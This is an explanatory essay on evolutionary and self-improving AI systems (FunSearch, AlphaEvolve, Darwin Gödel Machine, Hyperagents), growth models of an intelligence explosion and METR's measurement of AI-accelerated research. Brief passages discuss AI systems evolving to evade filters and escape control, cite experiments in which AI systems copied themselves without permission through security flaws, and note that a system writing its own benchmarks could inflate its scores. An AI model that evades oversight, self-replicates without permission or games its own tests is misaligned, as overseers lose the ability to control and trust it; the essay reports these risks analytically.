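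Researchers at Harvard evolved virtual creatures with no set goal except to survive. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* reports that large, stable environments and rich senses were key to behaviours such as travelling long distances to gather resources. Faster hardware could help by allowing larger worlds.

*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) found a threshold in a simulation of how technology develops. Past this threshold, some runs kept going for all 10,000 generations or reached the maximum complexity the program allowed. One condition for crossing it was having enough resources to discover and adopt improvements. Because the model's rules determined how complexity could grow, the result shows that such a threshold is possible, but not that genetic algorithms have one.

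*TerraLingua* (2026) puts language-model agents in a shared world with no preset objectives. Agents like these may well do more surprising things than Tierra's programs did, but they start with abilities learned through gradient descent.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *PNAS*, April 2026) argues that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in the full Darwinian sense and contrasts two ways this could happen. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control which systems reproduce. In the "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that spread best become common. Tierra was a small, contained ecosystem of this kind.

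Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. But *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that AI developers select for intelligence, which could make systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Imperfect control would make this worse. If a filter removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of those that can evade it, a population of a million ordinary copies and a thousand evaders becomes 10,000 and 500 after one round, and 100 and 250 after two.

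The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but doubts that it is close. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that even coding agents that edit themselves reproduce according to their scores on tests that people chose, so people are still breeding them. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. This is only partly reassuring, because a chess program doesn't have to understand people or act outside the game.

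Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without permission by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability, but it would make an ecosystem possible. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, called for measurable thresholds because regulators otherwise can't tell when a system has become able to evolve.

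Each scenario has a drawback for anyone hoping to evolve general intelligence. Breeders can select for intelligence only as far as their tests can measure it. In an ecosystem, no fixed test limits evolution, but selection favours programs that get copied, and intelligence is only one way to get copied. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but changes its hosts' behaviour in ways that help it spread. A population of programs could likewise keep evolving, and do a great deal of harm, without becoming generally intelligent.

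## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

A random change to a computer program usually breaks it, which is one reason evolutionary runs stall. In model-guided evolution, a language model writes the changes instead. Language models have learned from vast amounts of code that people wrote, so their changes usually make sense as code, and some are good ideas.

### One round of the loop

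The search keeps a database of programs and their scores, which serves as its population. Each round has five steps:

1. Pick one or more parent programs from the database, favouring those with high scores.
2. Put them into a prompt (the text that the language model receives), usually with their scores and a description of the problem.
3. Have the language model write a changed version.
4. Run the new program and score it with a fitness function, which a person has usually written.
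5. Add it to the database if it works. Programs with poor scores rarely become parents.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the third step with a program that trains an image-recognition network. The language model writes that the network has only three blocks of layers and that a bigger one could learn more complex features. It then doubles the number of blocks and adds a standard technique that helps networks perform better on new pictures. Random mutation would have had to produce all those edits by chance.

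Like the experimenter in Turing's 1950 proposal, a language model can sometimes trace a weakness to its cause and think of a fix. It can also make large jumps. In the four-digit example from the previous section, mutation had to flip every digit of 0111 at once to get from 7 to 8, but a language model that knows what the digits mean could try 1000.

Model-guided evolution is the closest thing in use today to the combination in the original claim, because it uses neural networks, evolutionary search and fast hardware together. But gradient descent trained the network, and evolution only searches through the programs the network writes. The method's successes are therefore evidence of what evolutionary search can do with a capable network, but they are little evidence about whether evolutionary search could have found that network.

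### FunSearch

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues used language models to mutate programs, evolving code for virtual robots. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places that paper at the start of this line of work. A little later, FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that made the approach famous, used it to make new discoveries on open mathematical problems, as Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

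Its best-known result is about cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, no three of them on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 (lines may wrap around the edges). The largest cap set in a flat 3 × 3 grid has four points. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knows the size of its largest cap set.

People wrote most of the program, which gave each point a priority and then went through the points in order of priority, adding each one unless it would complete a line. The search evolved only the function that set the priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same priority. The best version produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, though only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

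The database used a genetic algorithm with several separate populations, called islands. Every four hours, FunSearch emptied the weaker half of the islands and restarted each with a top program from a surviving island. A prompt normally contained two parent programs from the same island, so the language model could combine their ideas, performing recombination as well as mutation.

FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. On a test with 100,000 items, the common rule exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, and the evolved rule exceeded it by 0.03%. The evolved rule filled a bin only when the fit was very tight, and otherwise left a gap big enough for another item.

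In a related problem, an evolved program raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Researchers read the program and noticed that it used a symmetry nobody had specified. When they restricted the search to symmetric solutions, the bound rose to 2.2202, so most of the gain came after a person had understood what the search had found.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues took about a million samples from a language model whose weights stayed fixed. AutoML-Zero, which used random mutations, could have covered more than eight trillion programs in its main experiment. A million is very few for an evolutionary search through programs, though the two projects' tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

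### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a larger system from the same company, can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines, while FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, partly because it uses much better language models. In the 2025 experiments, a fast Gemini model supplied many suggestions and a stronger one fewer but better ones. The database uses ideas from MAP-Elites to keep the programs varied.

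AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The method students learn takes 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years, nobody improved on this with a method that also works on blocks, except in an arithmetic with only two numbers. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers.

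Saving one multiplication in 49 is a reduction of about 2%, but the saving recurs at every level when a program splits a large matrix into blocks. Splitting 1,024-by-1,024 matrices takes five such levels, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a program that uses gradient descent to search for such methods. It started from a standard version of the program. Over 15 mutations, the language models added random noise, changed how the program chose its starting values, and added a penalty for answers far from whole or half numbers, so that rounding would give an exact method.

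Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

Google used an early version to decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. The evolved rule gives every available machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job needs and m is the share of its free memory. If a job needs a tenth of each, the score is −2.2. If it needs a tenth of the processing power but half of the memory, the score is −5.8. The highest score wins, so the rule avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors still have capacity to spare. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste.

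AlphaEvolve also sped up a low-level routine, called a kernel, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing the tile size made it 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of that time. Optimizing the kernel took days instead of months.

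AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. Novikov and colleagues call such gains "moderate" and say that each round of this feedback loop takes months. The change shortened training but did not make the resulting model any better at proposing mutations.

### AlphaEvolve in 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed many more uses. Google's engineers now regularly use the system to design the next generation of its AI chips, and one of its circuits has been built into the silicon. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

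Mathematicians, including Terence Tao, have used AlphaEvolve to help solve problems that Paul Erdős posed. Tao says it lets them quickly search for counterexamples to a conjectured inequality before they try to prove it. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google made the system generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

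These results are useful and span a wide range of fields. Most improve a number that a computer can calculate, such as an error rate or a running time, as General Electric's evolved jet engines did in the 1990s.

### How much does the evolution contribute?

Novikov and colleagues tested whether a language model could find many of these programs if simply asked often enough. They ran a version of their system without evolution, which gave the language models the same starting program every time. It did worse than the full system on both problems they tested, the matrix methods and the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. A version that used only a small language model also did worse on the matrix problem.

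That experiment shows that building on earlier programs helps, but not that selecting the best ones does, because the version without evolution did neither.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares code evolution with two simpler methods. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random handful of those that ran, and asks for another batch. Good programs are no more likely than bad ones to appear in the prompt, so new programs can inherit from earlier ones without selection for fitness.

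They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem:

| | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| At least as good as AlphaEvolve's published result | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Sequential sampling beat independent sampling on four problems, tied on three and lost on two, so building on earlier programs seems to help a little. But selection did not give ShinkaEvolve a clear advantage. The comparison is limited because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one, while the two simple methods each managed 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. These results don't show how much of AlphaEvolve's lead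 came from evolution and how much from its budget or expert advice.

The way people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the comparison had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also made a difference. ShinkaEvolve found a record-level arrangement of circles in a square in three runs out of three with them, but in one out of three without them.

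*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) objects that these simple methods don't consistently beat both ShinkaEvolve and AlphaEvolve in any area and do worse in the three areas it tests. But it also proposes its own simple method, which it presents as better than evolution, so it doesn't defend complicated evolutionary systems.

On this evidence, the language model and the people who frame the problem probably contribute more than selection does, at least in short runs. Selection might matter more in long runs, where many small gains can build up, but a $20 experiment can't test that.

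### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve usually improves programs that do jobs other than writing improvements, but some newer systems improve the program that writes the improvements. Their inspiration is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, 16 years after his thesis on evolving better ways to evolve. A Gödel machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was beneficial. In practice, such proofs are almost never possible.

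Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system, DGM for short, evolves coding agents. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files, and since the agent is itself made of files, it can edit its own code. One run went as follows:

1. The archive started with a single simple agent, which had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.
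2. In each round, DGM picked a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores had a better chance, as did agents with few working children, and no agent's chance ever fell to zero.
3. The parent's logs from earlier tests went to a language model, which suggested one new feature. The parent then added that feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempted 10 coding tasks. If it could still edit code, it went on to 50 more, and the most promising agents went on to a further 140.
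5. Every agent that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The final agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single piece of text, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing the best.

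The language model's weights never changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered both the first agent and the best one on SWE-bench, so the whole gain came from better tools and procedures around it. Zhang and colleagues say an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its language model, but they did not try this because of the cost. Even without training, a single run took about two weeks.

The researchers also ran DGM with parts removed. In one version, the first agent made all the changes, so improved agents never modified anything. Its scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Another version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system did better than both. Two ancestors of its best agent scored worse than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

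A search that tests many agents on few tasks can select one that was lucky rather than capable. Gideoni and colleagues found this with several methods that search for procedures to solve competition maths problems. With only three tests per procedure, every search picked one that did worse on new problems than a majority vote among the model's answers. DGM's gains are too large to be mostly luck, and they carried over to other tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

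When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the earlier language model, the first agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. The newer model was no better than the earlier one with the simple tools, but it scored 9.5 points higher with the evolved ones, a gain that came from Anthropic's training and not from DGM.

### Good at the job, or good at improving?

DGM is based on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself, since both involve writing code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption and found that an agent's own score predicted poorly how good its descendants would become. The measures that DGM and a similar system called SICA use to pick parents correlated at only 0.27 to 0.44 with the later success of an agent's line.

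Their alternative judges an agent by its whole family, which biologists call a clade. It adds up the tasks that the agent and all its descendants have passed and divides by the number they have attempted:

| | Agent | First child | Second child | Family total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Family B | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 37 of 60 (62%) |

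In this made-up case, the founder of family A is the better coder, but the founder of family B produces better successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B's founder as the next parent. Its measure correlated with later success on the two benchmarks at 0.78 and 0.63. On SWE-bench, its best agent scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for DGM, and its search used less than half the processor time. Another of its agents matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of tasks.

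The poor correlations are evidence against the idea that better performance automatically leads to an intelligence explosion. An agent can get better at solving problems without getting better at producing successors, even when both tasks are programming.

### Improving the improver

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) draws a distinction that helps to sort these systems. Repeated optimisation produces better and better solutions with the same method, while recursive self-improvement requires the method itself to get better.

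By this standard, AlphaEvolve's matrix result is mostly repeated optimisation, because the same language models wrote the first mutation and the fifteenth. A small exception is that AlphaEvolve also evolved some of the instructions in its own prompts, which improved its results on the matrix problem. DGM goes further, because better agents wrote later changes and the version with a fixed improver levelled off. But people wrote the procedure that turned an agent's test results into a suggestion for what to change next, and no agent could edit it.

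*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that performs a task and another that modifies the whole program, including itself. The distinction matters most outside coding, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry, for instance, has not become any better at editing its own code.

The new system did about as well as DGM on Polyglot, although nobody had designed it specifically for coding. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and at designing rewards for training robots, where DGM did poorly unless people customised it. Hyperagents also gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance across generations.

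The best evidence that the improver had improved came from testing it on a new subject. Hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were good at producing agents to grade olympiad-level maths solutions. When the researchers transferred the two parts separately, nearly all of this benefit came from the part that makes modifications, so the improver itself had improved, though on a small scale.

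*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes such systems as "fully open-ended". Zhang and colleagues are more careful, noting that the tasks, tests and language models stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments, and that they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that systems across the field have improved the way they produce later changes in limited settings, but that nobody has shown that such improvement reliably accelerates.

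Schmidhuber calls recursive self-improvement "true" only when a system can change its own learning algorithm in any way a computer allows, within a framework that keeps only useful changes. Hyperagents come close to this for the code around a language model, but most of their ability comes from the model's weights, which they can't change.

Interest in these systems has grown quickly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) searched for preprints with "recursive self-improvement" or a variant in the title or abstract and found 173 by 17 October 2026. Of these, 153 were from 2026, including 55 from the first seventeen days of October. The preprints include surveys and opinion pieces as well as experiments. Newer systems include *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) and Live-SWE-Agent, which, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while working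 on a problem.

### What people still supply

In each of the main experiments, people chose the language model, the test and the task:

| System | Language model | Scorer | Task and starting point | What evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Codey, with fixed weights | A scoring function for each problem | A mathematical problem and most of a program | One function |
| AlphaEvolve | Two Gemini 2.0 models | Scoring code for each problem | A problem and a simple working program | The parts of the code that the user marks |
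| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with fixed weights | Coding benchmarks | Coding tasks and a simple agent | The agent's own code |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Existing models such as GPT-5 mini | Coding benchmarks | Coding tasks and a first agent | The agent's own code |
| Hyperagents | Existing models, with fixed weights | Benchmarks in four fields | Tasks in those fields and a simple agent | The agent's code and its method of improving itself |

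Defining a valid solution can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which hidden constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. For example, someone who asks for the densest arrangement of circles must also make sure the scorer rejects circles that overlap even slightly.

The company Recursive Superintelligence wants to automate much of this work. Its co-founders include Jeff Clune, who worked on POET, DGM and Hyperagents, and it employs Clune's four co-authors on the DGM paper. The investment firm GV helped lead a $650 million funding round that valued the company at $4.65 billion. GV says the company's systems are meant to identify their own limitations, write their own benchmarks and rewrite their own code. The first goal is a system with the abilities of "50,000 PhDs", which would begin by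 doing AI research.

Avida's programs ran out of tests once they could perform every task on the list. A system that writes its own benchmarks would avoid this problem, but it could raise its scores by writing easier tests, or tests that reward what it already does well. Somebody would need an independent way to check that a higher score meant a more capable system.

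## Would a self-improving system speed up or slow down?

An independent test could show that a system had improved itself, but not whether its next improvement would come sooner than the last. The timing depends on how much harder each improvement is to find and how much faster the improved system can search.

### Getting past the human level

Chalmers argued in his 2010 essay that an intelligence explosion needs an extendible method, and he counted machine learning and artificial evolution as extendible. He expected that if people reached human-level AI through machine learning, they could soon improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. He was less sure about copying a brain, because a perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original, although it might run faster.

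Learning has since passed the human level in some fields. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that a language model could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits many recent gains in maths and coding to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This method doesn't need people to demonstrate solutions, so human skill doesn't limit it, but a program must be able to check the answers.

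Much less evidence supports Chalmers's view of evolution. Running a genetic algorithm for more generations is easy, but runs usually stagnate long before they produce anything like general intelligence. Nobody has been able to test whether evolution would continue past that level.

### A simple growth model

Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, on a fixed set of computers, and that software twice as good does twice as much research per day. Let r be the number of times the software doubles in quality when the total research effort to date doubles.

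If r is 2, the software doubles each time cumulative effort grows by a factor of √2, or 1.41. Say the effort so far is 100 units. The next doubling takes 41 units of work, the one after takes 59, and the one after that takes 83. Each doubling needs 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the software doing the work is now twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41/2 = 0.71 times as long. For any r, the factor is

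2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 16 months | 53 years |

With r at 1, growth is steady. With r at 0.7, the software keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate fades towards zero. In reality the supply of chips is also growing, so progress would fade more slowly than this. Improvements get harder to find in every row, but growth still speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

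With r at 2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 41 months, however many doublings there are, so in the model the software becomes infinitely good in the fourth year. Physical limits prevent that. The eleventh doubling would take 11 days, the twenty-first about nine hours and the forty-first 30 seconds, but chips run at a finite speed, and it takes time to train and test a new model. Every task also requires some minimum amount of computation, and software that had reached the minimum could not double again. So r can't stay above 1 forever. If r is above 1 today, growth would accelerate for a while, but we can't work out from the model how long that would last.

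### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the cumulative effort behind it grew. If the software became twice as good every 12 months while cumulative effort doubled every 18, r would be 1.5.

In 2024, Epoch AI published estimates of r for several kinds of software. It got about 1.4 for image recognition, based on how quickly the computation needed for a given accuracy had fallen, and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In the growth model, progress would speed up at the image-recognition figure, with each doubling taking about 0.82 times as long as the last, and slow down at the chess figure, with each doubling taking about 1.19 times as long. Neither estimate is for a language model.

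Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used evidence of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden later used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years if the first doubling took one year. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, so there would be no explosion.

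These figures could be wrong in either direction. Researchers had increasing computing power for their experiments during the years in question, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to research effort may have come from the extra computing power, which would make r too high. But measuring only how much more efficiently systems perform old tasks leaves out new abilities, and that would make r too low.

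Even the top of the range is too low for some descriptions of an intelligence explosion. In an example by Nick Bostrom that Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The growth model requires an r of about 4.5 to produce those numbers.

### Can research speed up without more chips?

AI researchers learn what works by training models, which takes chips. A better language model can suggest more ideas per day, but if the chips are already busy, the extra ideas have to wait to be tested.

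In the growth model, an experimental bottleneck could turn an explosion into a slowdown, even with the same r. Suppose research output depends equally on thinking and on experiments, so that doubling the thinking alone multiplies output by only 1.41. With r at 1.4, each software doubling takes 1.64 times as much work as the one before. Without the bottleneck, research output would double each time, so each doubling would take 0.82 times as long as the last (1.64 / 2). With it, each doubling takes 1.16 times as long (1.64 / 1.41).

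Those on Eth and Davidson's side can reasonably answer that better software also reduces the computation experiments need. If a training run takes half as much computation, the same chips can do twice as many runs. Better researchers can also choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models and stop the bad ones early. But some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. If the leading models keep growing, the experiments that matter may have to grow with them, and more efficient training would then not allow many more of them.

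In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test whether researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. In their basic model, they could. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements, so more of one was little use without more of the other. The result depended on which experiments they assumed a laboratory needs, which is what the two sides disagree about.

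### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best measurement so far of AI's effect on AI research comes from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, and data on who had contributed to which advances.

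METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

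That interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

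METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. He also said that many of METR's conclusions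 matched his own.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises some weaknesses that METR itself listed. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

The measurement also leaves partly open whether progress is accelerating. If progress doubles in speed once and stays there, growth is faster but steady, as when r is 1. An intelligence explosion needs the speed to keep rising. It may be doing so, since Anthropic's documents for its recent models had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and then at 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. But all these figures lie within METR's confidence interval and come from overlapping data, so the rise could be noise.

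The result can't be used to estimate r either, because the growth model assumes that AI does all the research. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

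METR found no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. However, it was not confident in this finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Faster staff and faster progress

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. The employees answered quickly, and a person can work much faster without the company's models improving that much faster.

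Counting lines of code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that eight times as much code still implies more than a doubling of a researcher's total output, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The argument assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful because a language model can produce a long program as easily as a short one.

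Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a clearer way to think about such claims. AI is speeding up a company's technical staff fourfold if the company would be equally happy to have no AI but have every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The article says it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing this much speedup.

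Even if the staff really worked four times as fast, progress would not be four times as fast, because the experiments would take as long as before. If thinking and experiments matter equally, as in the earlier example, progress would double. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, the staff would have to work 2.9 times as fast. This makes METR's estimate more striking than a similar figure for individual productivity, but it is also a reason to wonder whether the estimate is too high.

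### Diminishing returns and the sceptics

In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, the writer Ramez Naam argued that no intelligence explosion was imminent. According to Noahpinion's summary, he argued that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in ability would speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress would take exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

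METR's data count against that last point, though it was defensible at the time. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at released models can see one jump, at the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same rate as before. The case for a lasting change in the trend depends on models that only people with access to Anthropic's data could test.

Naam's argument about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of progress in AI has cost more than the last, and concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since ideas get harder to find even when r is 2. Rising costs make an explosion least likely if most of the money goes to chips, because better software can do the work of more researchers but can't manufacture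 the hardware they need.

Salvaggio describes a separate experiment that tested whether AI can choose what to research. Researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, without showing them the papers, and the human authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and kept going when an approach had clearly failed. Salvaggio takes this as evidence that success on checkable tasks won't lead to runaway improvement. It is evidence that the agents tested couldn't run a research programme alone. But METR found that people were still providing the direction at Anthropic, and progress there had apparently sped up anyway.

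### Forecasts after November

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. In August the group's forecasts had hardly moved, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers, assuming that the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. A speed-up of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5.

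Less than three months later, METR's assessment changed their minds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

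They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

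The methods share much of their evidence, so the closeness of their dates is less reassuring than it looks. Most depend on data from Anthropic, and the earliest date is based on assuming that METR's result is correct. That date moves later if the forecasters also assume the speed-up was only 1.2 in May, because fewer of the model's fastest runs fit both figures.

If an observation has less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. At the bottom of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it has sped up progress by a factor of only 1.24. Mowshowitz says the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a result at the low end of METR's range would have surprised few people.

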